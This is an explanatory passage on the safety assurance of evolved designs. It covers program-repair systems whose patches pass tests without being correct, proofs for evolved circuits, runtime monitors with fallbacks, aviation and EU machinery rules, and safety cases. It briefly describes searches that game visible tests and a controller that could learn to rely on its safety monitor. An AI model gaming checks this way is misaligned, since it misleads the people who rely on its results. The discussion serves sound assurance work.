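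Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete, and report that it produced at least as many test-passing patches as each of the three earlier systems. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that a search has found a real repair. They also describe a more successful system, ClearView, which observes what normally stays true while a program runs and uses this to build its patches. It patched nine of ten security faults, and at least four of the patches were correct.

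In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, evaluated automatic repairs of student programs with two independent sets of tests. One set guided the repair, and the other showed whether the repaired program worked on cases the search had not seen. On programs that already passed most tests, the repair tools were as likely to break passing tests as to fix failing ones.

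Smith and colleagues made the same comparison with novice programmers, whose repairs also fitted the visible tests too closely. The tools did no worse than the novices, although a more experienced colleague would normally review a novice's patch.

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found that adding automatically generated tests was of limited use in repairing 224 faults in real Java programs. The extra tests often changed which patch the repair system produced, but they were not effective at turning an incorrect patch into a correct one. A generated test needs the correct expected output, and a computer can't get that from a faulty program.

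The problem persists beyond the systems in which researchers first measured it. In 2025 the software-testing conference ISSTA invited a plenary talk on the paper by Qi and colleagues as one of the conference's most influential papers. Two of the code-evolution systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied in 2026 had the same weakness. Language models propose more sensible changes than GenProg, which edited code without regard to its meaning. But as long as a system selects programs by their results on visible tests, separate tests or human review are still needed to check that the selected program is correct.

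### Proof inside the search

For some designs, a computer can replace the tests with a proof that covers every possible input without trying each one. Zdenek Vasicek and Lukas Sekanina, of Brno University of Technology, have worked on this for digital circuits. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits and therefore 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years for a single candidate.

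The simplest version looks for a smaller circuit that does exactly the same job:

1. The search starts with a circuit that is known to be correct. The data list its gates, with the type of each gate and the sources of its inputs. This representation is called Cartesian genetic programming.
2. A mutation changes the type of a gate or one of its connections.
3. A program connects the candidate and the original circuit to the same inputs and adds gates that output 1 whenever the two circuits disagree.
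4. A solver, a program for logical problems, looks for an input that produces a 1. If it finds one, the candidate is wrong and the search discards it. If it proves that none exists, the two circuits are equivalent.
5. The search keeps an equivalent candidate if it is no larger than its parent.

In this version, a circuit must be correct to survive. Correctness is not one term in a weighted score, so being very small can't make up for being slightly wrong.

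Other searches allow small errors to make a circuit smaller or reduce its power use. For example, a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers normally needs four output bits, because 3 × 3 = 9 and three bits can only represent numbers up to 7. If the circuit returns 7 for 3 × 3, it needs only three output bits and is wrong by 2 for one of its sixteen possible inputs. *Designing Approximate Arithmetic Circuits with Combined Error Constraints* (2022) describes how such searches modify an exact circuit and score each candidate on its error and electrical properties. It reports that evolutionary algorithms give significantly better results than several other search methods.

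A computer can check the error of a circuit this small on all sixteen inputs, but for a large circuit, a solver has to prove that no input makes the approximate result differ from the exact one by more than the permitted amount.

Researchers who evolved circuits from scratch struggled with a multiplier for two three-bit numbers, but later work has handled much larger circuits. *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits* (2020) cites 2015 work by Vasicek on optimising circuits with hundreds of inputs and thousands of gates. The survey *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021) lists a 2017 paper in which Sekanina, Vasicek, Vojnar and others produced approximate 32-bit multipliers with formal guarantees on their error.

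The difference arises largely because these searches begin with a complete, correct circuit, which also serves as the specification. Evolution improves a design that somebody has already produced. Advocates in the 1990s had a larger role in mind for it, but the evolved robots lacked the guarantee that comes with these circuits.

A proof can take a long time, and some circuits are much harder to verify than others of the same size. The method in the 2020 paper therefore steers evolution towards circuits that the solver can check quickly. Johnson and Butler of NASA had earlier argued in *Design for Validation* that, in conventional engineering, formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system to suit it. People who set up an evolutionary search can apply this advice through the representation or the rule for survival.

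These proofs treat gates as perfect switches, so they don't cover timing, temperature or manufacturing faults. Engineers can rely on the chip maker's design rules for much of that. A search that relies on these proofs could not have produced Thompson's circuit, because the circuit's behaviour depended on physical effects that are not in the logical description. A bound on the error also doesn't show that the error is acceptable, since a multiplier that is off by 2 may be harmless in a camera but useless in a bank.

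### Proofs about neural networks and state machines

Robot controllers take more effort to specify than multipliers, because there is usually no correct version to compare them with. Engineers can still prove particular properties. Suppose that the signal to one wheel is

−4f + 2a + b + 0.5

where *f* is the reading of the front sensor, *a* and *b* are two other sensors, and all readings lie between 0 and 1. A negative signal turns the wheel backwards. An engineer wants to know whether this always happens when something is close in front, with *f* at 0.9 or more. The worst case has *f* at 0.9 and both other sensors at 1, which gives −3.6 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.1. The signal is still negative, so the property holds for every possible combination of readings.

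EvoStick's networks for robot swarms have nearly this form, so a person could verify such a property with a pocket calculator, even when the network itself is hard to interpret.

Networks with intermediate units are harder to verify. In a common type, each unit is either switched off or passes its signal on, and the network follows a different simple formula for each combination of these states. Thirty units allow up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but the computation required may still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

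State machines suit another technique, model checking, in which a program works through every state a system can reach. Vanilla's controllers have at most four states, so a computer could easily establish that a robot on a black floor can start to wander only through a particular transition. It could also calculate probabilities. For example, if a stopped robot has a one-in-four chance of setting off at each step, the chance that it stays put for ten steps is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%.

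In both cases, the proof covers one controller, not its surroundings. Whether the robot avoids the wall depends not only on a wheel turning backwards but also on the robot's speed, the floor and the accuracy of the sensor. To prove that there will be no collision, somebody has to model all these things, and that model reintroduces the reality gap. For a swarm, the model also has to cover every robot. Twenty robots with four states each have 4²⁰ combinations of states, about a trillion, without counting their possible positions.

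Littlewood and Strigini described two weaknesses of proof. The more fundamental is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. The other is that proofs can contain mistakes, including mistakes by the software that produces them. They expected better techniques to reduce that risk considerably. Nearly two decades later, they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, so engineers could not say how much confidence a proof deserved.

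### Monitors that hand over to a simpler controller

If nobody can prove an evolved controller safe, engineers can restrict what it can do. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an arrangement for self-driving cars in which a "doer" proposes each action, a "checker" approves or rejects it, and a "fallback" takes over when the checker rejects too many actions. Only the checker and the fallback have to be simple enough to verify, so the doer can be as complicated as its designers like.

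A robot that travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. If the checker and the brakes together take a tenth of a second to react, the robot covers another 0.1 metres before it starts to slow. A checker that applies the brakes whenever the free distance falls to 0.35 metres would prevent collisions with stationary objects whatever the evolved controller commands, and an engineer can prove this without examining the controller.

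The proof still assumes that the distance sensor and the brakes work as stated, and that stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe for a robot in a corridor, but an aircraft has no equally simple fallback. The checker also protects only against the dangers that somebody listed, so a robot that stops in front of every wall could still knock a vase off a table with its arm.

Most checkers for real traffic are less clear-cut, because they have to predict what other road users will do. They can raise false alarms, which may cause needless braking, or miss dangerous actions and let them through. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses, which a cruder log would record only as four failures. They show that an assessor who has only the total can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use it cautiously.

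It can also be difficult to tell which kind of error occurred. If the car brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulator. At ten decisions a second, 50,000 decisions take less than an hour and a half, and successive decisions are too alike to count as independent trials. The number of independent trials therefore limits what engineers can claim from testing this kind of checker, just as it does for the doer.

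A checker based on a proof, like the one for stopping distance, remains valid when the doer changes, so it is one of the few ways to limit a controller that evolves during use. If engineers have only measured a checker's reliability, their measurement may no longer hold after such a change. Salako and Muhammad's method assumes that the checker keeps receiving the same mix of situations, but a new controller may steer the car into different ones. A search that runs with the checker switched on could even produce a controller that relies on it, for example one that drives at full speed towards walls and leaves the braking to the fallback.

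### Whether the specification is right

All these proofs start from a property that somebody has written down. GenProg's program that always returned an empty list could be formally proved to produce output in order for every possible input, but it would still be useless. Even if the specification also required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, a program could meet it and be too slow to use.

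Gaps in the specification are more dangerous in an evolutionary search than with a human programmer, who usually fills them with common sense. Formal proof during the search removes candidates that violate the specification, but not those that satisfy it in unintended ways.

Writing formal properties forces people to say exactly what they want, which Littlewood and Strigini count among the benefits of formal methods. Engineers can also test a specification before they rely on it by checking whether it rejects designs they know to be bad, such as a sorting program that always returns an empty list or a robot that never moves. A short evolutionary run can supply more bad designs for this test, provided somebody recognises the loopholes they exploit.

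How much formal proof can establish depends on the problem. For multiplication, the specification is a page of undisputed arithmetic, which is one reason the circuit work has succeeded. Engineers could prove that Bentley's table won't tip under a given load on its edge, but they would have to choose the load. A seismic expert rejected the underground maps at a glance, but nobody had a definition of plausible rock that a computer could check.

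## What safety reviewers and regulators require

Before an airliner can carry passengers, an aviation authority has to accept the evidence that it is safe. Authorities ask for tests and proofs, but they also want to know how the design came about. Their rules record what engineers have learned to demand of one another, so the rules show which parts of engineering judgement an organisation must be able to document, whether a person or a program produced the design.

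A conventional safety review covers four things. Engineers identify the hazards and estimate how much harm each would do. They keep a traceability record, which links each part of the design to the requirement it serves and the test that checks it. They explain their choices where the requirements left options open. Someone who did not create the design checks the work.

### An evolved controller under the rules for airborne software

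The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same standard as ED-12C. DO-178C sets objectives for software but does not prescribe how to write it. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a fault could have.

| Worst effect of a fault | Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code that the tests must exercise |
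|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 | No set minimum |
| None | E | 0 | 0 | No set minimum |

Suppose a manufacturer evolves the software for an airliner's wheel brakes in a simulator, stops the search and submits the best design for approval. The software is a small neural network that reads the pedals and the wheel speeds and sets the pressure on each brake. The review would go roughly like this:

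1. Engineers work out what would happen if the brakes failed or locked, and set the software level accordingly. The answer depends on what the brakes do, so the evidence is the same as for any other controller.
2. Engineers write high-level requirements, such as releasing a wheel within 50 milliseconds once it starts to skid. The fitness function can't take their place, because in a weighted score a shorter stop can make up for a slower release. But people can write these requirements for an evolved controller as easily as for a conventional one.
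3. Engineers refine them into low-level requirements, which are so detailed that a programmer can write the code without further information. This evidence is missing, because the search went straight from a score to a finished network.
4. The traceability record links every piece of code to a low-level requirement. This is missing too, since there are no such requirements to link to.
5. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. They can test the high-level requirements, but the measurement means little for a neural network.
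6. Independent reviewers check the requirements, the code and the tests. They can review everything people wrote, but there is no reasoning behind the network's weights for them to examine.
7. The manufacturer keeps track of every version of the software. This is easy for a design that no longer changes.

The manufacturer could write the low-level requirements by describing the finished network, for example "multiply the pedal reading by 0.73", but tests would then confirm only that the code matches a description of itself. DO-178C allows requirements that don't follow from a higher one, called derived requirements, but engineers have to justify each of them and report it to the people who assess the hazards. A conventional design might have a few dozen derived requirements, whereas every weight in an evolved network would count as one, and the only justification would be that this combination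 of weights scored best.

The problem is smaller for some representations. In a state machine made of hand-written modules, engineers can trace each module to a requirement and justify it in the usual way. The search determines only the modules' numerical settings and the connections between them. A manufacturer that expects a strict review therefore has reason to choose such a representation before the search begins, even if a neural network might score better.

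In the fifth step, tests at level A have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose hand-written code applies the brakes only if the pedal is down, the wheel is turning and the wheel is not skidding. Four tests are enough, one in which all three conditions are true and three in which a different condition is false each time. If the tests miss part of the code, a test or requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose and must be removed.

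A simple neural network only multiplies readings by weights and adds up the results. A single test can run every line of its code, and there may be no decisions to cover. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage doesn't measure. Full coverage is therefore much weaker evidence for a neural network than for hand-written code.

DO-178C doesn't forbid automatic design. A tool that generates code needs its own approval, called qualification, only if the manufacturer relies on it to replace a required check. If people verify the output in full, they don't have to qualify the tool. This suits evolutionary search, because a program that changes code at random would be very hard to qualify. But full verification includes checking the code against its low-level requirements, so the same gap remains.

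### Evolved hardware

DO-254, which RTCA published in 2000, applies similar principles to airborne electronics such as programmable chips. It treats a device as simple if tests and analysis can show that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions. For any other device, the manufacturer has to provide much more evidence of a disciplined design process. At the two highest design assurance levels, the manufacturer also has to do further analysis, for example to show that the tests have exercised each element of the circuit.

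By this definition, Thompson's tone detector was complex despite its small size, because a change in temperature could make it fail. A reviewer would also have asked about the unconnected cells, which a designer would normally remove but this circuit needed.

The multipliers that Vasicek and Sekanina evolved would probably do better in a safety review, because they have a proof that covers every possible input, which is better evidence than most conventional circuits have.

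NASA approved the evolved antenna for its three small satellites on the basis of measurements, without requiring anyone to explain each bend in the wire. Measurements at the relevant angles and frequencies are enough for an antenna because it behaves similarly between the measured points. Software may behave differently between tested inputs, so its reviewers rely heavily on the design process.

### Rules for machine learning in aviation

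Machine learning breaks the link between requirements and code at the same point as evolutionary search does. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee's first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), examined whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and set out what a new standard would need.

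That standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* describes the sequence of development steps at the core of the standard. The draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The target for publication was June 2026 in slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), but the end of 2026 on the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

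The same web page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities." This fits an evolutionary search, since two runs usually produce different designs, but not a typical frozen controller, which always gives the same output for the same sequence of inputs. Such a controller is difficult to review because nobody can derive its outputs from a written requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the November 2025 proposal prepares for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the different areas of aviation. Neither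 level clearly fits a controller that sets brake pressure many times a second without a human in the loop.

The proposal covers data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning. An evolved controller may have had no training data set, because it learned from scores in a simulator. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA lists the evidence it expects from an AI system, including requirements, robustness tests, version control and a clear link to the safety assessment. It also expects manufacturers to control how they collect and select data, and how representative the data are. For the evolved brakes, the closest equivalent would be evidence about the simulator, such as whether it included enough wet and icy runways.

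### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation

Robots and other machines on the ground come under different rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. One reason for the change was doubt about whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before a product goes on sale. The regulation exempts machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories. This exemption probably covers most of the evolved robots researchers have built, but a company that sold such a robot would have to comply.

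For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the product itself and declares that it meets the requirements. For six higher-risk categories, it must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Two of the six cover components, or systems built into a machine, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure a safety function, such as stopping the machine when a person comes too close.

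The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A controller that keeps evolving in use clearly fits the ordinary meaning of the word, but a frozen one may not. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term also covers systems that finished learning before they went on sale. In its view, the risks come from how such systems acquire their behaviour, so they remain after learning stops. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit if more products needed them.

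The regulation's wording fits the narrow reading better. When manufacturers place a machine on the market, they have to assess hazards that they can foresee "as an intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests changes after the sale. But the text doesn't rule out the wider reading. The official guide might settle the matter, but its editors were still working on it in April 2026, according to draft minutes of the EU's Machinery Expert Group (2026).

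The Machinery Regulation also doesn't specify whether "machine learning approaches" include evolutionary search. In 2026 the EU adopted a list of AI technologies that puts "search and optimisation" in the same category as expert systems, separate from machine learning. But the list is meant to describe what notified bodies are competent to assess, so it doesn't settle the meaning of the regulation. An authority would probably regard an evolved neural network as machine learning. It would be harder to classify a short evolved formula that way, and an evolved bracket contains no software.

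The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems to. A frozen controller that performs a safety function could also count as a "logic unit", a category on a second list of risky products. According to the Machinery Expert Group, manufacturers can assess products on that list themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards (officially recognised technical ones) that cover all the relevant requirements. If no such standard covers an evolved controller, its manufacturer must use a notified body whichever reading is correct.

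Manufacturers can also avoid the question by keeping evolution out of the safety function. If an evolved controller steers a delivery robot and a separate conventional monitor stops the robot before it hits anyone, the monitor performs the safety function. The two categories for self-evolving systems would probably not apply to the steering controller.

### What a machine may change in use

The regulation has further requirements for the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. Here it does not mention machine learning, so a controller that evolves on-line comes under them whatever its method. Manufacturers have to make sure that:

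- the machine does not act outside its defined task and area of movement
- the machine can record data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer or user has to keep for a year
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

For all machines, the regulation also prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while it is learning. This severely restricts on-line evolution, because a search may have to cause damage before the score can penalize it, as in Lehman's example of the broken vase. On-line evolution is therefore acceptable only if even the worst variant can't hurt anyone, for example because the robot is too light and slow or because a monitor limits it.

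Where relevant, such machines must also communicate what they are going to do and why, in a way their operators can understand. A robot that runs an evolved state machine could report that it is stopping because it has reached a black floor. For an evolved neural network, a programmer would have to add an explanation, and somebody would need to check that it matched the real cause.

The technical file must include drawings, test results and explanations of how the machine works. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it must also describe, where appropriate, how the manufacturer developed and tested the system. Authorities can request the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance. A manufacturer could supply the weights of an evolved network, but the regulation describes source code as understandable to humans, and humans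 can't understand a list of weights.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postpones most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the act lists by use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

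The Omnibus also changes how the AI Act applies to machinery. Manufacturers would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

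The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, so its provisions on self-evolving behaviour may be in force for more than 18 months before the new AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that no harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist yet. Until they do, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, once those are ready.

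In aviation, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts rules for AI safety components.

The difference between off-line and on-line evolution runs through all these rules.

| Rules | Design evolved off-line and then frozen | Design that keeps evolving in use |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-254 | Apply in full, with traceability as the main obstacle | Apply to every new version, so each change needs new evidence |
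| EASA's 2025 proposal | Likely to matter for evolved neural networks, less clearly for other designs | Difficult to combine with EASA's demand for control over versions |
| Machinery Regulation, compulsory outside assessment | Disputed | Applies if the system performs a safety function and counts as machine learning |
| Machinery Regulation, limits on self-evolving control systems | Disputed | Apply to machines with some autonomy |
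| AI requirements for machinery, due by August 2028 | Apply if the design counts as high-risk AI | Apply if the design counts as high-risk AI |

### Whether to judge the product or the process

Some engineers argue that a review should judge a product by what it does, such as whether a brake releases a skidding wheel in time, regardless of how it was designed. A well-documented process can still produce a dangerous design, and human designers often write down their reasons only after making a choice, or can't fully explain it. If an evolved controller and a hand-written one pass the same tests, it seems arbitrary to reject the evolved one because nobody can explain why one of its weights is 0.73.

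The opposing view is that the design process provides evidence that no product test can replace. As shown earlier, nobody can run an aircraft system long enough to demonstrate the reliability it needs. People who derive a design step by step also have to think about each part, and they sometimes notice hazards that nobody would have thought to test for.

A simple calculation shows when the origin of a design matters. Suppose 1 in 10 designs from an unfamiliar process contains a dangerous fault, compared with 1 in 1,000 from an established one. If present, the fault shows itself in one trial out of 1,000. The probability that a design has the fault although it has passed *n* trials is

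P = q(1 − p)ⁿ / (q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q)

where *q* is the share of faulty designs and *p* is the chance that the fault appears in a trial.

| Trials passed | Chance of a fault, unfamiliar process | Chance of a fault, established process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | About 1 in 11 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 22 million |

A hundred trials hardly change the estimated chance that a design is faulty, so a reviewer who ignored the design process would be ignoring most of the available evidence. After 10,000 trials, even the design from the unfamiliar process is probably good enough for many uses. But if the fault appeared only once in a billion trials, 10,000 trials would provide almost no evidence about it, and the process would matter again. The shares of faulty designs in this example are invented, and nobody has measured them for evolutionary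 search.

Tests that a search used to select a design are weaker evidence about that design than fresh tests are. So even someone who cares only about the product, not how it was designed, needs to know how many candidates the search tried, how it scored them and which tests it never used.

The product view is therefore reasonable for an antenna, a bracket or a slow robot, where tests can cover nearly everything that matters, but it fails for level A software. The Machinery Regulation combines the two views. Authorities can order a manufacturer to withdraw a machine that turns out to be dangerous even though it meets every requirement, and they can also act against a manufacturer for an incomplete technical file when the machine is safe.

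### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. British regulators use safety cases for railways and offshore oil platforms, among other things. Its author starts with a general claim and divides it into smaller ones until each can be supported by a test, a proof or other evidence.

For a delivery robot with an evolved controller, the main claim might be that the robot will not seriously injure a pedestrian. The argument could run as follows:

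1. The motors can't drive the robot faster than 1 metre per second, according to measurements with the controller at full power.
2. At that speed, a separate monitor stops the robot before it reaches a stationary person. A proof supports this, along with tests of the sensor and brakes.
3. The evolved controller can't switch off or change the monitor. The wiring diagram and an inspection support this.
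4. If someone steps into the robot's path too late for it to stop, the impact is too weak to cause serious injury. Crash tests with a dummy support this.

None of these claims requires an explanation of the evolved network. An engineer has to give reasons for accepting the controller, which can be quite different from reasons for designing it that way. A safety case could therefore make up for the gap in traceability. Aviation authorities also leave some room for this approach, since they treat DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance but not the only one.

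This argument would not work for an airliner's brakes, because a monitor can't make the aircraft safe by switching them off. The monitor could hand control to a conventional controller, but then the manufacturer would have to design and certify that controller too. The evolved controller would have to perform much better than the conventional one to justify the extra work.

A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A high score could just as easily mislead someone writing a safety case for an evolved design. An independent reviewer should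 therefore look for evidence against each claim, perhaps by running a second evolutionary search for situations in which the controller fails.

### Who is responsible for an evolved design

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer has the same duties whether or not a person chose the design's details. A manufacturer is anyone who makes a machine, or has someone else design or make it, and sells it under their own name. Anyone who makes a machine for their own use is also a manufacturer. The manufacturer has to ensure that somebody carries out a risk assessment, and can't pass this duty to a search algorithm or to the supplier of a language model.

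It is usually fair to hold engineers responsible for the evolved designs they approve, because people still make the decisions that matter most for safety, including whether to put a design into use. An engineer who can't explain a weight in an evolved controller can still be responsible for accepting the controller without adequate tests. But this is fair only if the engineer had enough time and information to examine the design and the authority to reject it. Otherwise, the company that set up the approval process bears more of the blame than the person who signed.

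Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine changes after the sale. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain additional protective measures. Whoever makes such a change generally takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

Fiorella is an imaginary gardener whose computers design new behaviour for her robots while she travels to each customer. If the manufacturer sold her the robots for that purpose, it planned the changes, so its risk assessment has to cover every behaviour the search could produce in any garden of the intended kind. If Fiorella adds a search of her own that the manufacturer did not foresee, and it makes the robots dangerous enough to need new safeguards, she may legally become the manufacturer.

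After an accident, investigators can ask a human designer why the machine behaved as it did, but for an evolved design they depend on the records the manufacturer kept. The regulation requires machines to support a log of safety software versions that stays available for five years after each upload. It does not explicitly require a record of the candidates the search rejected or of the scores people tried and abandoned.
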